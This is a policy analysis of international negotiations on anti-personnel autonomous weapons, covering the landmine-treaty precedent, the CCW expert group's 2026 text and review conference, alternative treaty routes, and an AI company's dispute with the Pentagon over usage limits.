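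The withdrawals give opponents of a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons a strong argument. The five countries are democracies that had complied with the mine ban treaty, and they left it when they thought they might need mines against an enemy that had never joined. They might well leave a ban on autonomous guns for the same reason, since the guns would guard the same borders.

Supporters can answer that more than 160 states remain in the treaty and that it held for a quarter of a century. The states that withdrew did so publicly, with six months' notice, so their withdrawals are not evidence that members had been cheating in secret. Better inspections would not have kept Finland in, because it was worried about Russia, where inspectors had no right to go.

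| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Anti-personnel autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In wide use at the time? | No | Yes | No, apart from mines |
| Harm already visible? | Very little | Thousands of victims a year | A few disputed reports |
| Expected military value | Low | Moderate | Disputed, perhaps high |
| Evidence a breach leaves | Unusual injuries | The mine itself | Often none |

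Governments are under less pressure to ban autonomous weapons than they were with mines, which had left large numbers of victims in hospitals. Autonomous weapons also look more useful than blinding lasers did. But few armies depend on guns that select human targets, so most would be giving up only a future option. The landmine treaty is good evidence that a ban can reduce harm without the great powers, but much weaker evidence that a country expecting an invasion would keep to one.

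### The text that states agreed in September 2026

States have spent the past three years negotiating in the CCW, where any member can block a decision. Their expert group, the GGE on LAWS, worked from a shared draft. The 18 December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (2025), described autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does, but added identifying a target to the tasks that the weapon does by itself. It also said that a weapon still fits the description if a human has set the parameters of its targets. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol 14 No 1* explains that the chair added this sentence because some participants feared that the word "identify" would narrow the description. Under that sentence, a commander who uses the wider loop is still using an autonomous weapon.

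The December draft prohibited weapons that nobody could use in line with IHL, and the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States were to ensure this by, among other things:

- keeping the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
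- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- preventing the weapon from significantly changing its mission by itself
- making sure that it could be switched off in time, or would disable itself

Nothing on this list requires an operator to approve an attack. The draft also contained no prohibition on targeting people, which the ICRC and the campaigners had wanted most. The closest provision was a recommendation that states restrict autonomous weapons to targeting "military objects", which, read literally, would exclude soldiers. But its stated purpose was to protect civilians and their property, and it was worded only as something states "should" do, so it would have been a weak basis for arguing that a sentry gun may not shoot a fighter.

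At the expert group's last meeting, Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the latest draft or something stronger (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The organization still wanted the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people, but was willing to leave that for later negotiations. This was a sensible tactic in a forum that works by consensus, though it meant the group finished without settling the question that most divides the two camps.

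The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours of the last day revising it behind closed doors. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, relaying the Washington Post, reports that the two delegations removed a reference to ethics, requirements for weapons to be predictable and reliable, and a provision that humans should review military targets identified by AI before an attack. If the review provision covered every target, it was the closest the text came to requiring an operator's approval.

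Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists other ways the text was weakened. The final version no longer mentions design and development, or the need to explain and trace what a weapon did. It refers only to IHL, where earlier drafts referred to international law in general. The narrower wording would matter for a sentry gun on a peaceful border, where human rights law sets a stricter standard for killing than IHL does.

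Under the final text, complying with the law still requires control and human judgement. The word order is probably deliberate. The December draft had "human judgement and control", and Human Rights Watch had asked the group to attach "human" to both nouns. In March, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the American delegation had refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The phrase that delegates used after the adoption, "control and human judgement", does not, on a strict reading, require the control to be human.

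The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, shows how differently governments understood what they had agreed. Italy's delegate said that the text allows control to be exercised "directly or indirectly". A commander who had set limits on a gun hours earlier could argue that she was controlling it indirectly. The American delegate praised the "tremendous progress" on the human element. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the result was well below its expectations.

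On the main dispute, the text is much closer to Welsh's Draft B than to Draft A. It calls for human judgement and limits on the weapon, and it lets the weapon choose which person to attack. Even so, Russia and the United States have now accepted that complying with IHL requires some form of control and human judgement. They have also accepted a common description of the weapons, after the group had failed for years to agree on one.

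### The Review Conference of November 2026

The members of the CCW hold a review conference every five years. At the previous one, in December 2021, they agreed only to consider proposals during ten days of meetings in 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing a majority from opening negotiations.

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting for the 2026 conference that his country's position had not changed and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that no other state supported the demand. Several formal meetings were cancelled because of disputes like this, according to The News International's *UN talks fail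 to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

The United States also opposed a binding treaty, but it proposed five years of work on voluntary guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told the Guardian the Russians had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had looked for a compromise.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon and lists Israel, Russia and the United States among the opponents.

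Reports differ on France and Germany. Antena 3 lists them among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, while IBTimes UK lists them among those that wanted a timetable for binding rules. France's own statement in September fell somewhere in between. Its delegate said that the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but that France would help find whatever could win consensus.

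The compromise came at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the new mandate gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that the secretary-general had hoped for a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call to prohibit weapons that directly target people.

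The new mandate is stronger than its predecessor because the group is supposed to write the instrument itself, rather than only a set of elements that it might contain. But the consensus rule applies throughout, so Russia or the United States can reject a particular clause or refuse to make the result binding. Supporters of a ban on targeting people would have to persuade both governments to accept a rule stricter than the text those governments weakened in September.

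Estimates of support for a treaty vary because they count different things. Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries calling for new law in 2021. By September 2026 it counted 76 in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members (55%). The largest figure comes from the UN General Assembly, where any government can vote and none has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states supported a First Committee resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument.

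The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 152 votes to 4, another in 2024 by 166 to 3, and a third in December 2025 by 164 to 6. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. The resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote for talks without promising to accept the outcome. The votes suggest that most states want to discuss a treaty, but they are weaker evidence that those states would sign one, especially one that banned targeting people.

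### A treaty without Russia and the United States

Governments that want a binding treaty don't have to wait for the CCW. It has produced no new weapons ban in 30 years, and states negotiated the bans on mines and cluster munitions elsewhere. Antena 3 says the CCW has produced no new weapons law at all in that time, but this overlooks a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argued in November that states can agree a treaty within 15 months, the Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine reports. The landmine treaty took 14 months from Canada's invitation to the signing.

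States could also take a treaty to the General Assembly, which can adopt one by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly also includes countries outside the CCW. Their exclusion from some of the November talks led to a row on the last day, and Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president.

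Panama has raised a third possibility, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 members that want negotiations would be enough to call one. But the conference would have to adopt any protocol in the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus, so this route would probably require consensus too.

Opposition to leaving the CCW goes beyond the countries that oppose a treaty. Russia and India argued against it in September, but so did South Korea and South Africa, and South Africa wants a clear mandate to negotiate. They worry that separate forums will produce competing rules and that a treaty without the main military powers will not affect the armies most likely to use these weapons. A state that had just joined a strict treaty might also see less point in spending two more years on a weak one.

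Whether targeting people can be banned at all will probably depend on the forum. In the CCW, any government that wants to keep such weapons can block a ban, so a text that everyone accepts will most likely permit them under conditions. Outside the CCW, willing states could adopt a ban and even require hardware interlocks, but at first they would bind mainly themselves. The landmine treaty did influence some states that never joined, though apparently not Russia. The United States stayed out, but it hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after 1991, and it stopped exporting them until 2024, when it supplied some to Ukraine.

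Willing states could also use the next two years to draft a strict text among themselves while taking part in the expert group, and then move it to the General Assembly if the CCW fails in 2028. This would put some pressure on the governments that prefer delay, but it would also give them a reason to accuse the others of negotiating in bad faith.

### What a supplier can refuse

A company that makes military software can set limits on its use without a treaty. Anthropic, whose Claude model the Pentagon was already using on classified networks, tried this in 2026. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic would not accept this term for the mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

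In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI was not reliable enough to power them. He wrote that partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine were vital to the defence of democracies, and that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the technology more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. His objection is much narrower than the campaigners', because it would no longer apply if AI became reliable enough.

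The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote the same day that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. The department objected to a company deciding how the armed forces may lawfully use what they buy. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

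The Pentagon's argument has some merit. Unlike a company, an elected government answers to voters for its wars, and an army cannot easily plan if a supplier may withdraw a product it depends on. But any supplier may decline to sell something it believes will fail, and few people would expect a manufacturer to provide a fuze it considered unsafe.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day. The contract language it published bars using its system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Unlike Anthropic's similar limit, this one depends on the Pentagon's own rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require an operator's approval, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The clause may therefore add very little to the limits the Pentagon has already set for itself.

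Anthropic's limit was also narrow in practice. American forces still used Claude to help identify and rank targets in Iran, which the limit allowed because people made the final decisions. A supplier may have little way to check how a customer uses its model on a classified network, and the customer can switch to a competitor. Small drones and sentry guns also don't need a large language model. The Zaporizhzhia drones ran on a small Nvidia computer, and a company that sells thousands of these computers cannot know which will end up in weapons.
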